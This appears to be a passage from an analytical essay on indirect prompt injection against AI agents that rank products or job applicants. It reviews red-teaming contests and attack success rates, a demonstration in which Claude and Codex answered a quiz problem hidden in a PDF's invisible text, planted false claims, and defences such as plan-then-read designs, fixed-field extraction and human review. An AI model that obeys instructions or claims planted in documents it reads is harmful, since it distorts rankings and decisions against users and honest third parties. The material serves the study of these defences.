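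*How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later contest that dealt only with indirect injection. Participants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. The paper reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and that every model failed at least some of the time. With that many attempts, a single failure by a model would be little evidence of how vulnerable it was, so the finding mainly shows that none of these models was immune.

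Anthropic's coding tests also show how much the success rate depends on the attacker. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. By September, Gray Swan had a stronger version of its attacker Shade, trained for longer on more varied attacks, which succeeded in 91% of attempts on the newer Opus 5. Anthropic considers this attacker far better placed than a real one because it had practised on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. The original Shade had practised on them too, but it succeeded against the same model in only 2.7% of attempts.

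Changes to a benchmark can also change a model's score. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 originally scored 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, but September's system card listed the same model at 4.8%. Between the two results, Gray Swan and Anthropic dropped some older models from the comparison, which allowed them to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. They also began including answers from fallback models. A buyer comparing 2.0% for one model with 4.8% for another could therefore be comparing results from two versions of the test.

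### A sixth question on a five-question quiz

Training a model to reject injected instructions assumes that it can tell which instructions are injected. An instruction to leak a password is easy to recognize. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, November 2026) describes a harder case.

Howard's team wrote an algebra quiz with five questions and an optional challenge, and made two PDF files that looked the same. The second contained text that a reader couldn't see but software would extract. This hidden text included a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation, and stranger requests, such as for the AI system to identify itself or provide a cryptographic signature. The researchers gave each file to two AI assistants, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

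Both assistants added a sixth answer with the altered file but not with the ordinary one, and both solved the equation correctly. Claude explained that the extra problem was not on the printed page and that it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI "as document content, not instructions", but it still solved the sixth problem. Neither assistant visibly complied with the odder requests.

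The demonstration ran each assistant only once with each file, so it gives no failure rate. It does show that the assistants refused the requests that were plainly meant for a machine and followed the one that looked like the rest of the quiz.

The quiz told the reader to simplify, solve and factor, and the user wanted the assistants to do all of that. A model that refused every instruction in a document would have answered none of the problems. The assistants had to decide which instructions the user's request covered, and nothing about the sixth problem's wording set it apart from the other five. The difference was that a person looking at the page couldn't see it. A model that receives only the extracted text may have no way of knowing that the problem was hidden, and hidden text often has an innocent purpose, such as making a scanned document searchable.

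The assistants arguably behaved well. The user had asked for a complete answer sheet, the extra answer did no harm, and Claude and Codex both disclosed where the problem came from. Howard objects that the document's author had enlarged the task without the user's permission. This objection is stronger when the agent is judging something. Suppose a school asks an agent to compare suppliers using the buying guides on their websites, and Corran's guide includes "range of colours" in a list of points to compare. The line isn't addressed to an AI system and following it wouldn't be dangerous, but it would still shift the school's criteria in Corran's favour.

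Training can make a model stricter or more lenient about following instructions in documents. A stricter model will ignore some instructions that the user wanted it to follow, while a more lenient one will let authors like Corran add to its task. The ICML organisers relied on models following such added instructions to catch reviewers who had promised not to use AI.

### Whether the problem can be solved

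In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's report on Opus 5. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the same view that month. Neither statement settles how rare successful attacks can become.

The case for optimism is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen with reasoning switched on. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%. Seven months later, only two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded against Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's computer-use test, in two of 14 scenarios. The tests may have changed in between, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large drop.

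The Decoder also reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. In September's browser test of 110 scenarios, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 had no failures once Anthropic switched on all its safeguards. Zero failures in 110 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% in similar scenarios, but the result is still far better than any developer could have offered in 2023.

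Reducing how often injected instructions succeed protects rankings better than it protects secrets. A defence that fails one time in a thousand may not protect a company's customer list, because the attacker needs to succeed only once, but an attacker who wants to sell chairs needs to succeed often. If only one agent in a thousand obeys Corran's sentence, the school will almost certainly get an honest ranking, and Corran will gain so little that the risk of discovery may outweigh it. Security engineers have good reasons to demand a guarantee, but a market can still work with a small amount of cheating, as it does with human buyers.

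This argument depends on the low rates applying to the agents people use. Anthropic's best figures are for expensive models, in some cases with extra safeguards, and for attacks that ask for something harmful. A recruitment platform or online shop that processes millions of documents may choose a small model that follows injected text far more often. The tests also show that the rate depends heavily on the attacker's skill. On the evidence so far, the strongest models are getting better at handling obvious instructions from careless attackers, but a patient attacker with a commercial motive remains a problem.

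### Evidence without instructions

Even if training made a model follow instructions only from the developer and the user, the model would still accept Corran's false claim of one-week delivery, because the claim contains no instruction.

The instruction hierarchy can't settle this, because it ranks sources by their authority to give instructions. A supplier has no authority to tell the agent how to rank chairs, but it is often the best source on its own delivery times. Trusting suppliers less would also penalize Ashby and Brill, whose figures are true. The model needs a reason to doubt one particular claim, and that reason usually comes from outside the page, such as from a delivery record or a previous customer's complaint.

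Attackers would probably lose little by switching from hidden instructions to planted evidence, which already worked far better in SearchGEO. Better training against injected instructions may even lead more of them to switch.

Reasoning alone can't fully protect an agent either. A model can detect that a one-week delivery time is unusual for a small supplier, or that three reviews share the same phrases. But if a lie is consistent with everything else on the page, reasoning longer about the same text won't reveal it. The agent has to get information that Corran doesn't control, or the system's builders have to limit how much a single unverified claim can affect the decision.

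## Safeguards outside the model

A developer who wants to limit the effect of a supplier's text on a ranking faces a difficulty that most security work avoids. Engineers usually protect an action by keeping untrusted data away from it. A page about chairs should not affect whether an agent sends money, so a well-built agent makes the same payment whatever the page contains. A ranking can't work like that. Write it as a function of the task T and the documents the agent reads:

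R = f(T, D₁, …, Dₙ)

R would be worthless if it stayed the same whatever the documents contained. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that retrieved material "must influence the answer or retrieval provides little value". In security systems that label data, this influence conflicts with keeping the answer trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual rule, under which anything computed from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. A ranking of suppliers therefore becomes untrusted as soon as the agent uses its first untrusted page.

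The documents should influence the ranking only through facts about the items. Let xᵢ be the true facts about item i, such as its price and delivery time, and let c(Dᵢ) be the facts its document claims. A sound ranking then meets two conditions, where g is a fair comparison of facts:

f(T, D₁, …, Dₙ) = g(T, c(D₁), …, c(Dₙ))

c(Dᵢ) = xᵢ

Corran's request to come first breaks the first condition, because it changes the ranking without stating any fact about chairs. The false delivery time breaks the second. Software can largely enforce the first condition by controlling what reaches the judging model, but it can't make a false claim true. This is an argument, not an experimental result, though the measurements that follow mostly fit it.

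### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program before the agent opens any page. For the school, the program might fetch the three pages, use a second model to extract the price, delivery time and guarantee from each, and sort the results. The second model reads the pages but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the second model's output in variables.

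Corran's page therefore can't add a step, such as a payment. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which analyses this kind of design formally, an injection "can only make an answer wrong, and the Plan then uses that answer".

CaMeL's designers acknowledge the limit. Two of them, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr, co-wrote *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), which gives the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. If an agent only produces rankings, the only thing an attacker can target is the content of its answer.

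Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to websites in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. Their agent, Baya, writes and tests its whole program before it contacts the live site. They compared it with two ordinary agents that decide each step after reading the most recent page. The figures are averages over three models, with four websites for ordinary tasks and two for attacks.

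| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced its actions | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | $0.16 | 60 s |
| Ordinary, browser and direct site commands | 66.7% | 16.2% | $0.34 | 87 s |
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | $0.70 | 327 s |

The attack column counts any step towards the attacker's goal. The browser-only agent never completed an attack, and the other ordinary agent did so with only one model on one site, in 5.6% of cases, so Baya's measured reduction in completed attacks is small. The costs also leave out the work of describing each website's operations by hand, which Baya needs before it can plan anything.

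More importantly for rankings, Chow and colleagues exclude what they call outcome manipulation, such as a seller's text that leads the agent to buy a counterfeit. Baya's 0% is not evidence that Corran would fail.

Their results do suggest a simpler protection. Of 627 programs that Baya wrote, only 11 needed a language model to read website content while running. The rest used ordinary code for jobs such as filtering and sorting. The school could likewise compare prices and delivery times with a few lines of code, and text injected to win first place would not affect the comparison. The school would still need a model to judge from reviews whether a chair is comfortable.

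Stricter controls can make an agent much less useful. In *SPA* (2026), attacks on a planning agent succeeded four times without checks on where data could flow and never in 949 runs with them. The checks lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mostly because they rejected plans that passed untrusted output to a sensitive tool. Such a rule would probably limit an evaluating agent more, since its job is to pass untrusted material to a judge.

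### Removing hidden text

Before the model reads a document, a system can discard anything a human reader wouldn't see. This removes hidden false qualifications as well as hidden instructions, so it suits résumés, where most hidden text is keywords.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested safeguards on 104 invented résumés, 72 of which contained an injection. Removing hidden text, cleaning up disguised characters and deleting known phrases left 12 of the 72 attacks (16.7%) effective, because reworded instructions got through. A separate detector missed four of the 72, all in visible text. Barach argues that applicants can avoid the detector by leaving an instruction visible, but that a recruiter may then read it.

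The screening model in this test was a simple program that Barach wrote, not a language model. It followed recognised instructions outside a marked block of candidate text, but text inside the block could only count towards the candidate's score. Marking the block therefore stopped every attack because of how he built the test, as he largely acknowledges. Roy and colleagues' screening test is better evidence for separating instructions from candidate text, since it used real models.

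Filtering and detection together took less than half a millisecond per document, but the documents averaged only 462 characters, and the software can't yet read PDF or Word files, the formats most people use for résumés. A strict filter can also remove legitimate text. In a scanned document, the only machine-readable text may be an invisible layer behind the image, so removing it would leave the system with no text unless it reads the image instead.

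Mu and colleagues advise employers to keep both the original and the cleaned version for later checks, and to watch for good candidates whom a defence wrongly rejects. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them automatically, because unusual formatting may come from a template.

### One item at a time

If the model scores each item separately and ordinary software sorts the scores, the model never reads one item's text alongside another's. Text injected into one item therefore can't lower a competitor's score, and if it asks for first place, the model has no list to reorder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this design for product reviews and résumés. A malicious résumé can still raise its own score, so an honest candidate can lose at most one place to each candidate who cheats.

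They add that a candidate could get the same benefit by sending a particularly good-looking résumé, but this underrates the problem. A weak candidate could match a strong one on paper only by lying about specific things, which an employer can check at interview, whereas an injected instruction can raise the score without leaving any false statement to check.

The best measurement is of changes in style, not injected instructions. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues had four open models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The models changed their verdict in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored them separately.

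Scoring documents separately reliably prevents injected text in one document from directing how the model compares it with others, but it may do nothing to protect that document's own score. Injected instructions also worked in Vo and colleagues' test, where the models judged each passage alone, and *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* found single scoring more vulnerable than comparative scoring.

Separate scoring also loses some information, because small differences are easier to see side by side and a model may use its scale inconsistently. When Tripathi and colleagues gave models answers of equal quality, separate scoring produced a tie in 85% to 93% of cases, and direct comparison did so in 2% to 7%. Ties were correct in that test, but an employer choosing ten of 500 applicants to interview has to break them.

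### Fixed fields

A system can go further and let the judge see only a short record of each item. For the chairs, one model would read each page and fill in a price, a number of weeks and a number of years. A second model, or ordinary code, would rank the records without seeing the pages. Because each field accepts only a number, the records can't carry an injected instruction to rank a chair first.

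*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposed restricting untrusted content to a limited set of data types. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues built a web agent that sees pages with all untrusted parts blanked out. To learn about a hidden part, the agent sends a question to an isolated model, which may answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list.

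On ten purpose-built websites, their agent completed about as many tasks as an agent without the defence, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost, and no attack took control of it. But some tasks on GitLab, a real software-development site, needed free text, such as the name of a requested feature, and the agent could complete those tasks only by asking the user to approve the text. The cost may also vary more than this range. When Chow and colleagues ran the same defence on 154 GitLab tasks, it averaged $4.01 and 469 seconds per task.

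Nikolić and colleagues describe a remaining attack, which they call selection hijacking. When the agent has to choose one of several items, planted text makes the isolated model give a wrong but valid answer about one of them. They suggest asking about all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering, which helps only when a single item should match.

Fixed fields therefore do little about false facts, such as the invented qualifications that Zhang and colleagues describe in résumés.

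The fields do make the attacker commit to specific lies. Suppose the school adds £1 to the price of a chair for each week of waiting and subtracts £2 for each year of guarantee. The adjusted prices are then £24 for Ashby (31 + 3 − 10), £26 for Brill (34 + 2 − 10) and £45 for Corran (42 + 7 − 4). If Corran falsely claims delivery in one week, its adjusted price falls only to £39, which is still the highest. To beat Ashby, it would also have to promise a ten-year guarantee, and the school could hold it to that. The weights are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much having to make such specific claims deters sellers.

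The format alone offers less protection if a field can hold any text. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) retested 649 attacks that had worked on a single agent. Splitting the work between a reading agent and an acting agent cut the success rate to 0.31% on its own, while a structured message format without the split cut it to 14.18%. Those attacks aimed at harmful actions. For a ranking, what the reading agent passes on probably matters more than which tools it has, so a free-text field for "other strengths" could undo most of the benefit.

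### Repeated claims and related sources

Hou and colleagues' defence merges repeated claims, so a seller cannot gain by saying the same thing many times. It also did much better than the alternatives when a seller put invented claims in every review. On GPT-5.5, the product rose 14 places with merging and 37 with only a warning in the prompt. It rose 32 and 30 places with defences adapted from *SCI-Defense* and *SafeGEO* (2026), which were designed for manipulated product pages.

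Hou and colleagues found that the defence slightly improved recommendations when there was no attack. It increased the text processed per recommendation from about 87,000 to 150,000 tokens and the time from 20 to 23 seconds, though a shop could merge the claims in advance. A single well-chosen false claim can still get past the defence.

When several websites make the same claim, the agent also has to check whether they share a source. Professional fact-checkers do this by leaving the page and tracing the claim to its origin, according to research cited in *LaunderBench* (2026). Language models are poor at it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models on news reports containing false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the false claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints under different outlets'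 names. A note saying that the reports all came from one story made no significant difference to phi4's results, but with the note Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims.

Their defence sorts reports that seem to copy one another into groups and shows the model one report from each group. Without the defence, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the lies inserted into real articles. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the reports were plain copies, 14% when a model had reworded them and 34% when the reworded versions also contained invented details. The defence also reduced phi4's acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. A second small model, Llama 3.2, improved by about as much on lies, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

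Metales and colleagues say that sources that make the same false claim without copying one another remain an open problem. The planted sources in SearchGEO would pose the same problem. Excluding pages that anyone can edit would make such sources harder to plant, but Corran could still set up three websites of its own.

Checking each claim separately before comparing sources might help. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models could usually identify the specific flaw in a bad statistic when they saw the claim alone. They mostly failed when it appeared among four sources, and telling them to verify the evidence did not close the gap. However, the models also criticised every valid claim they saw alone, so a separate check would need to distinguish serious objections from routine ones.

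### Sending decisions to a person

People can notice things that software misses, but their time is expensive, so a system needs a rule for when to request a human review. Let p be the chance that the model's decision is wrong, m the cost of a mistake and r the cost of a review. If the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile when pm > r, or p > r/m. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, used an r/m of about 0.64. At that ratio, a review is worthwhile only if the model's decision has more than about a 64% chance of being wrong.

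The study based the cost of a mistake on the company's lost business. In hiring, much of the harm falls on the rejected applicant, so an employer that counts only its own losses will review too few cases.

Estimating p is also difficult when there are many candidates. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found that a model's confidence becomes less reliable as the number of candidates grows. It proposes making a shortlist that very probably contains the candidate people would prefer, then choosing from it or declining to choose.

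Reviewing only close decisions can also miss successful injections, because an attack may make a poor candidate look like an obvious winner. People could review a random sample of clear decisions as well, along with any item whose position changes sharply when the system ranks it from its fixed fields alone. That seems sensible, but none of these studies tested it against injected text.

A human reviewer may just agree with the machine. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that a displayed score can anchor the reviewer's judgement and that unsupported reasons can look authoritative. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of such over-reliance in nine studies and no evidence in four. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic work from their own field.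 Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to take care, so the results may exaggerate the problem for recruiters, who have to deal with the consequences of a bad hire. However, a recruiter who is tired after reading 500 applications may behave more like the online workers.

Showing the reviewer the original document before the score would probably help, because an injection that distorted the ranking may also have distorted the model's summary.

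### Who answers for a manipulated decision

The known penalties for injecting text, such as court fines and rejected papers, come from institutions that already had power over whoever injected it. A shopping assistant that reads the open web has much less power over Corran, because if it ignores Corran's page, Corran can publish another.

Planted evidence seems easier to fit into existing law than injected instructions. A false delivery time misleads the buyer whether a person or an agent reads it, so ordinary rules against deceiving customers are the obvious starting point. Corran's request to be ranked first makes no false statement about chairs. A complaint would have to rest on the concealment or on the intent to interfere with someone else's decision, and there is little precedent for that.

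The author of the injected text may also be hard to identify. The text may have come with a résumé template, or a rival may have planted it to make Claude Opus drop a brand. Automatically punishing whoever appears to benefit would encourage that kind of sabotage. Some defences make the investigation harder. *SCI-Defense* notes that a platform can weaken attacks by rewriting every listing before ranking it, but this also alters honest listings and prevents the platform from identifying which one was manipulated.

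The organisation that uses the agent should share responsibility, because it chose what the model reads and how much weight to give its answer. A rejected job applicant can't see the other résumés and usually can't tell that anything went wrong. Only the employer and its software supplier can find out, and only if they keep the original documents, the extracted fields, the scores and the exact version of the model.

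With those records, an investigator could repeat the ranking many times with and without the suspicious text. If Ashby comes first in 80 of 100 runs without Corran's sentence but in only 15 of 100 with it, the sentence is very probably why Ashby lost the order. Researchers use the same baseline comparison in their experiments. It requires the original model, so a company that replaces its model every few months may be unable to repeat the decision by the time somebody complains.
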